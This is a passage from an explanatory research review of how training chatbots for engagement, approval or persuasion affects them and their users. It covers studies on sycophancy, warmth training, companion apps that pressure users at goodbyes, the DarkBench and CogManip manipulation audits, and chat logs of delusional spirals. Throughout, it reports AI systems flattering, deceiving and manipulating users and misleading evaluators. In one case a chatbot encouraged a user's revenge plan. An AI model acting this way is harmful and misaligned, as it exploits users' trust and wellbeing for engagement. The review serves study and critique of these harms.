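That argument is partly persuasive. Meta's trouble with thumbs-up predictions that favoured flattery supports the first reason. But a minority of users still has to reward the harmful reply consistently enough for training to reinforce it. The main experiments also had no competing reward for accuracy or safety, as a company's training normally would. They are good evidence that a chatbot trained on exploitable ratings can learn to target people, but they can't show how often ratings in a real product are that exploitable.

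Williams and colleagues didn't test their chatbots on real people because deploying them repeatedly would have been expensive and, with subjects such as addiction, possibly unethical. They instead cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), which found that training on human feedback could lead models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues argue that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

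Model size is another limitation. Harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is small by commercial standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because they think the feedback causes it. Their own attempt at longer planning doesn't yet support this, since conversations of up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two. But training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would do.

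### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write for an audience that was not designed to be gullible. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

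The model wrote two versions for each training text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom explained their thoughts and chose their preferred version. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate the majority's choice. A second method also trained it to predict what each person had thought about both versions. The model was told throughout to stay truthful and keep to the source. GPT-4o then compared the new messages with their sources and flagged problems.

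| Problem flagged, as % of messages | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
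| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harm on social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

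The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than the table does. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" means the trained Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

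Competitive success and dishonesty didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate even though training barely improved their win rate. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of further training of any kind.

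The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests the simulated audience was a reasonable guide to human choices in that task, but it doesn't show that people chose those descriptions because of the false claims.

### Training to persuade real people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained and tested AI models for persuasion with 76,977 participants. A company could use their main method, choosing replies with a reward model, to optimise for engagement instead.

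Adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about a political issue for two to ten turns. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

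Selecting each reply for its predicted effect reduced accuracy, but training the same two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised it by 4.89 points and didn't significantly increase persuasion. So training on persuasive material doesn't always make a model less truthful.

People are probably persuaded by the amount of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. Telling chatbots to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making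 more claims, and a company could end up with them without rewarding falsehood.

Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Conversations using this combination averaged 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. An AI system with web access judged accuracy, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

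Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the open models' accuracy less than these extremes suggest, and it increased persuasiveness less in commercial models. It added only 0.63 points to the persuasiveness of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. OpenAI's own training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed everything that changed between the two versions, so we can't conclude from this comparison that a reward for approval was responsible.

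The participants were real people, but they were taking a paid survey, so the setting was still artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot. They also suggest that AI could overtake elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI can outperform experts in written conversation.

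### Training for a warmer tone

A company can train a model for approval without using approval scores, for example by deciding that users like friendly chatbots and training it on friendly examples. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. The instructions asked for empathy, reassurance and the manner of a close friend, and told GPT-4o to leave every fact unchanged. The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, a large commercial model.

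The warmer models made more mistakes on questions with definite answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary. One question tested whether models would spread a story about hidden meat in shop-bought vegetarian food, and a warm model told the user that such food can sometimes contain it.

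The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original model corrects the mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues included a control that El and Zou's main comparison lacks. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The 2025 version of the study tested two models this way, and the 2026 version added GPT-4o, with a similar result. Further training alone therefore doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Their shorter replies explain only a small part of the gap in accuracy.

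Common tests showed little sign of the problem, as with the therapy chatbots. The warm models did about as well as the originals in broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. They had evidently kept most of their abilities but were less likely to answer correctly in open conversation, particularly if that meant contradicting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from human writing, because people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind.

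The experiment may exaggerate the problem in real products if users rarely share their feelings when asking factual questions, or if companies have better ways to train for both warmth and accuracy. It may also understate the problem, because the training conversations were much less intimate than those on a companion app. When the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, without further training, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs.

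## Trials with users: what keeps people talking and what it does to them

Simulated users can only approximate how people respond to a chatbot they have chosen to use. A company can find out directly by giving different versions to different users and seeing who stays, but few companies publish the results. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction, was an early exception. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make its chatbot as engaging as possible.

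### Rewarding replies that keep users writing

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The company trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it dull. It judged how engaging a reply was by what the user did next, which cost less than paying annotators. Under the "continuation" label, a reply counted as good if the user went on writing after it and as bad if the conversation ended there or soon after. Under the "retry" label, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to regenerate it.

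The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation and left the chatbot unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. If a user writes that she is going to bed, for example, three candidates might wish her good night while the fourth asks what is worrying her. A reward model trained on whether users keep talking will probably score the fourth highest. The app could therefore start discouraging people from leaving, even though nobody instructed it to.

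Live tests, usually lasting 12 hours, measured conversation length. Conversations were longer with a reward model than without one, and this gain rose by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training examples, reaching about 50% with 24 million. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, but the researchers kept to four because 16 needed more computing and slower replies shortened conversations.

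For the retention test, Chai divided new users into groups of at least 10,000 and kept each group on one system for 30 days. The table compares systems using three different reward models with one that used none.

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
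| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best result would raise that to about 13.

Of the two single labels, rewarding continuation lengthened conversations far more, but rewarding replies that users didn't regenerate raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, so that difference is probably real, but the one between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for such a gap. Pressing "regenerate" is also a fairly clear complaint, whereas sending another message is ambiguous.

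The retention gains also grew over the 30 days, so a test lasting a day or two would have understated them. Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84.3% of the time, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A reward model trained to predict three or more stars increased conversation length by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

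Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves. They didn't measure mood, loneliness, sleep or contact with other people, and they don't report how the winning replies differed from the rest. Their trial is good evidence that a company can raise engagement by rewarding it, but it doesn't show whether users were better or worse off.

### Pressure at the point of leaving

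When a user says goodbye, it is hard to argue that keeping her talking gives her what she wants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, they found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

Their audit covered six apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and classified any attempts to keep the user from leaving. The paper's summary describes the 1,200 farewells as real, although GPT-4o wrote them in conversations with real apps.

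PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

An audit of outputs can't establish whether engagement optimisation caused these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some creators may have intended their characters to be possessive. A model could also pick up clingy farewells from romantic fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics, even though it had published its method for prolonging conversations two years earlier. Flourish's result does show that a companion app can let people leave.

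To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. They then told each participant to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, five of which came from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
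|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics. The last column comes from a separate experiment.

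All five tactics kept people active for longer. The paper reports increases of up to 14-fold, though its averages give a ratio of nearly 16 for messages, seven for words and six for time. These ratios are high partly because people who received an ordinary goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic kept people active for an extra 82 seconds on average.

Much of this activity was people trying again to leave, though a company counting messages would record it all as engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many were polite about it, but some were annoyed, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

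Questionnaires suggested that people wrote more because they were curious or angry. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain it, even though some replies obviously tried to make people feel guilty. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint alone. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

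In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they were using the app. They rated every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Grabbing the user's arm and claiming to need her made participants much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint didn't, although it had kept people talking the most effectively. If real users react the same way, a company that checks retention will notice that clingy messages drive users away but won't notice anything wrong with the hint. However, participants only imagined using the app, and nobody measured whether users later left.

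The experiment with Jessie may also overstate the effect of emotional pressure. The ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, while the hint left it unfinished, so participants may have asked "What is it?" out of politeness. They were being paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Such a hint would be manipulative if it led to an invented secret, but legitimate if it led to a reminder about tomorrow's appointment.

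### Advice that takes the user's side

Bad advice from a chatbot can affect what someone does after closing the app. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about disputes with other people. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

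In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, those who read the sycophantic reply felt more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.53 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points. In what they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one.

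The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. For eight rounds, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who received approval felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and gave ratings about 13% higher when asked how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. A warm tone didn't change the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them whether a human or an AI had written the reply.

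Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so we can be confident that the replies caused these differences. It is less clear how much was due to flattery, because the comparison chatbot disapproved, and some of the gap may have come from its criticism making people more contrite. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

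Another complication in the live experiment is that nobody had established who was at fault. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly minor disputes. Some participants were presumably in the right, so it may not have been a bad thing that they were less willing to apologise. The experiments with imagined disputes largely avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the behaviour.

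The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and a stated intention to return after a single encounter. When Zhu and colleagues measured actual next-day returns to Ash, a prompt favouring honesty over agreement won one of the rounds. People may say they will return to a flattering chatbot and then not do it, or they may react differently on a mental-health app.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines what repeated flattery does to people's relationships. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers made the neutral version by running each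 reply through the model a second time to remove any approval. Cheng and colleagues' work had lacked this neutral comparison.

Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers think that feeling understood by a chatbot without any effort makes friends and family seem less satisfying by comparison.

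The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. Three of their four main outcomes didn't change significantly: how well participants felt other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. The fourth was participants' preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of personal advice, which was significantly weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, by 0.37 points. The trial therefore provides evidence of a modest change in how people regard human company and advice, but none that they withdrew from others.

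The evidence that human contact feels "more effortful" comes from a separate experiment with 592 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, they expected a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further. The researchers didn't check how any later conversation went.

In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%. These people tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that ran this comparison and released the most popular version to everyone would be overriding the preference of the other 45.4%.

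### Liking and wanting

First impressions can also be a poor guide to how people will feel later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that sought a relationship to different degrees, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. They set the strength of this behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activity.

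In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold, formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful. Moderate friendliness was more appealing than either coldness or intense friendliness, so a company that kept increasing friendliness would eventually make its system less appealing.

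Attachment developed differently. Averaged over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened as the novelty wore off. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it, which psychologists also see in some addictions. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

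Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Being sorry to lose something isn't a harm in itself. The result still matters for measurement, because a rating collected after one conversation overstates how much people will enjoy a very friendly chatbot a month later. Return visits also don't show whether users enjoy the conversations or merely feel attached.

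### Heavy use and loneliness

The most natural worry about engagement is that more time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. People often cite a randomised trial for this, but the link between heavy use and loneliness is not one of the trial's randomised results.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and decided how long to continue beyond that minimum. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the participant liked.

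People talked for an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, 42% longer than with text. This is direct evidence that a change in manner can increase use.

The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. At equal amounts of daily use, people with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent. The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, but both affected how much people used the chatbot. These comparisons hold daily use constant, so they don't give the full effect of switching someone from text to voice.

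The finding about heavy use is a correlation. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and had more signs of compulsive use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting scores, so the explanation can't simply be that heavy users were lonelier to begin with. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. To find out whether the extra time does harm, researchers would need to vary it at random, for example by encouraging some people to use the chatbot less.

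The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but a holiday or a change of season could have caused either change.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper using ChatGPT records, also links very heavy use with signs of dependence. It finds that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average over 981 people could therefore hide serious effects on a few of them.

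A longer study has the same difficulty with cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Continued heavy or intimate use was associated with lower well-being, and in a statistical model, less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of that link. Use a year earlier had no direct link with later well-being. The measures of current use, time with others and well-being all came from the second survey, so the data can't show which changed first. These users may have replaced their friends with a chatbot, or turned to one after losing touch with friends.

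Randomised trials have not so far shown such a replacement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, flattery made no difference to time spent with others, although three weeks of paid sessions may be too short for friendships to lapse. Some experiments have found short-term benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes work in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. An evening with a companion app may therefore help someone who would otherwise have watched videos alone, but may not help someone who would have called a friend.

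## Audits and chat logs from deployed chatbots

To measure how often chatbots send flattering or clingy replies, researchers either give many models the same prompts and score the replies, or collect logs of conversations that users had on their own. Trials can show how such replies affect people, but not how common they are.

### Scoring models for manipulation

The audit of companion apps looked only at goodbyes. DarkBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) published by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues in 2025, covers a wider range of behaviour. Its 660 prompts test for six categories of "dark patterns", a designers' term for features that steer users against their own interests. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Other AI models judge whether each reply contains the pattern. Across 14 models, the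 judges found dark patterns in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% to 61% by model. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate for user retention, at 97%.

DarkBench's prompts are meant to draw out the behaviour, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Each test is also only a single message and reply, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

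*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote most of the 1,000 scenarios, and the researchers removed duplicates and errors by hand. Each scenario describes a user with a dilemma and a weakness, such as someone near retirement who wants a better return on their savings but doesn't understand investments. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with the tested model, which wrote out its private reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o then read both the reasoning and the replies and scored the model on 15 manipulative strategies, each from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. One strategy, "dependency", includes withholding a solution to keep the user talking and disparaging other sources of help.

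Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points and scored significantly higher than the other nine. These four are among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference. The judge found no case of a model flatly denying something the user had experienced. Exaggerated empathy and steering the user while posing as neutral were much more common.

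These scores don't show what the models do unprompted. Yue and colleagues told each model that it was a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a "hidden KPI" (a performance target) that it must not mention, and described the user's vulnerabilities. They also told the judge that one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation if the model had planned it, and added "Do not give 0 lightly!" A total of 30 can therefore come from ten faint traces of manipulation or from a few serious cases.

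Fourteen trained annotators rescored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation with the judge was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' scores, though Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence of consistency. Their finding that manipulation wears down users' resistance is weaker still, because they had instructed the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hit a weak point, and the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

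When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, its dependency score, out of 10, rose by 0.70. When they told it to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, the score fell by 1.41. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to the simulated users' resistance. An engagement goal in a system prompt can therefore make a model more manipulative, but the effect depends on the model.

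### Tests that mistake tact for flattery

A judge that counts empathy as a warning sign may also penalise replies that are merely tactful. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues examine this problem in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026). In social psychology, receptiveness means showing that you have considered another person's view, whether or not you agree with it. "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" is receptive but still tells the user they were wrong.

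The researchers took Reddit comments that told people they had behaved badly and had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrite them in more receptive language. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on a combined measure of four common signs of sycophancy: validating feelings, using indirect language, accepting the user's framing and being positive.

In one experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who believed that person was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions. So a company that trained its chatbot to do well on these sycophancy tests could end up with advice that is just as sound but that people are less willing to hear.

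Isley and colleagues measured deference separately from tone by describing each dispute to a model twice, once in the words of the person involved and once as a neutral account of other people. A model scores 0.5 if it is equally lenient on average in both versions, and higher if it is more lenient towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they had no overall tendency to favour the user in these disputes. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56. But a model could also score 0.5 by being too lenient in some replies and too harsh in an equal number, and the test covers only one kind of pressure to agree.

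This critique does not affect some of the earlier evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with people whom a forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the models' verdicts differed as well as their tone. Tone and verdict can also be hard to separate in practice. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it answer first and then rewrite the answer more receptively, the score was 0.48.

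### Chat logs from people in delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a chatbot encourages a person's false beliefs over many conversations, and the beliefs grow. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some believed they had made discoveries such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot had become conscious. One person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

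The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, people reviewed 20 messages for each label, half of them chosen because the model had applied that label. The table gives the results for six of the labels.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that most reviewers accepted |
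|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it didn't have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The shares are averages across participants. The samples are small, but they suggest that the figures for sentience and romance are much more reliable than the one for grand significance. Moore and colleagues also count restating the user's words as sycophancy, but Isley and colleagues' work suggests it can simply be a sign of listening.

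According to the labels, the chatbot encouraged users in a third of the cases where they expressed violent thoughts. This figure also needs caution, because reviewers agreed with the labelling model on only three of the ten messages it had flagged as encouraging violence. Some cases are clear, however. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge afterwards, take it with her beside him.

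### Romance and the length of a conversation

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages tend to come before a long continuation. For each label, they fitted a separate regression, an equation that estimates how one quantity varies with others:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (label present) + β₂ × (share of conversation completed)

"Label present" is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't. The last term means the equation compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, such as halfway through. Because the outcome is a logarithm, β₁ translates into a ratio, e^β₁. If β₁ were 0.7, for example, about twice as many messages would typically follow a message with the label as one without it.

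On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

Romantic replies may have kept people talking, but the equation doesn't adjust for who is writing, and people who are already attached to a chatbot probably write more romantic messages and have longer conversations anyway. If one person has romantic role-plays of 1,000 messages and another has ten-message chats about recipes, pooling their messages would link romance with length even if romantic replies had kept no one talking.

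A few long conversations can also dominate the result because they contribute far more messages. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Moore and colleagues allowed for similarities between messages from the same person in their margins of error, but this doesn't remove the bias.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high. The chatbots therefore tended to respond in kind, but this doesn't show that their responses prolonged the conversation. Moore and colleagues write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". That goes beyond this evidence, although elsewhere they describe their results as correlations. A company could check the claim by running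 an A/B test with a version of its chatbot that declines romance.

### Long sessions and continued use

Chai's trial showed a gap between conversation length and retention, and the logs of an older chatbot show one too. Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot built to entertain people, from 2016 to 2019, before chatbots based on large language models arrived. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) analysed the complete logs of 2,000 Zo users. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than the average user, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average.

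Part of this pattern may come from how the averages are calculated. Someone who tried Zo once, for three hours, has a very high average, while a regular user's average includes many brief visits. Zo's poor memory may also have contributed, since Brinkman and Grudin note that people who poured out their hearts found it had forgotten everything a day later. The pattern may therefore be weaker for today's chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

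It also didn't hold for the most attached users. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend, only about 2% of interested users, averaged 40 exchanges per session over 10 sessions, compared with 18 exchanges over 4 sessions for those who mainly wanted to chat.

Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users relied on self-reports. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Initial use one standard deviation more intense than average was associated, through continued intensive use, with a small drop in later well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations.

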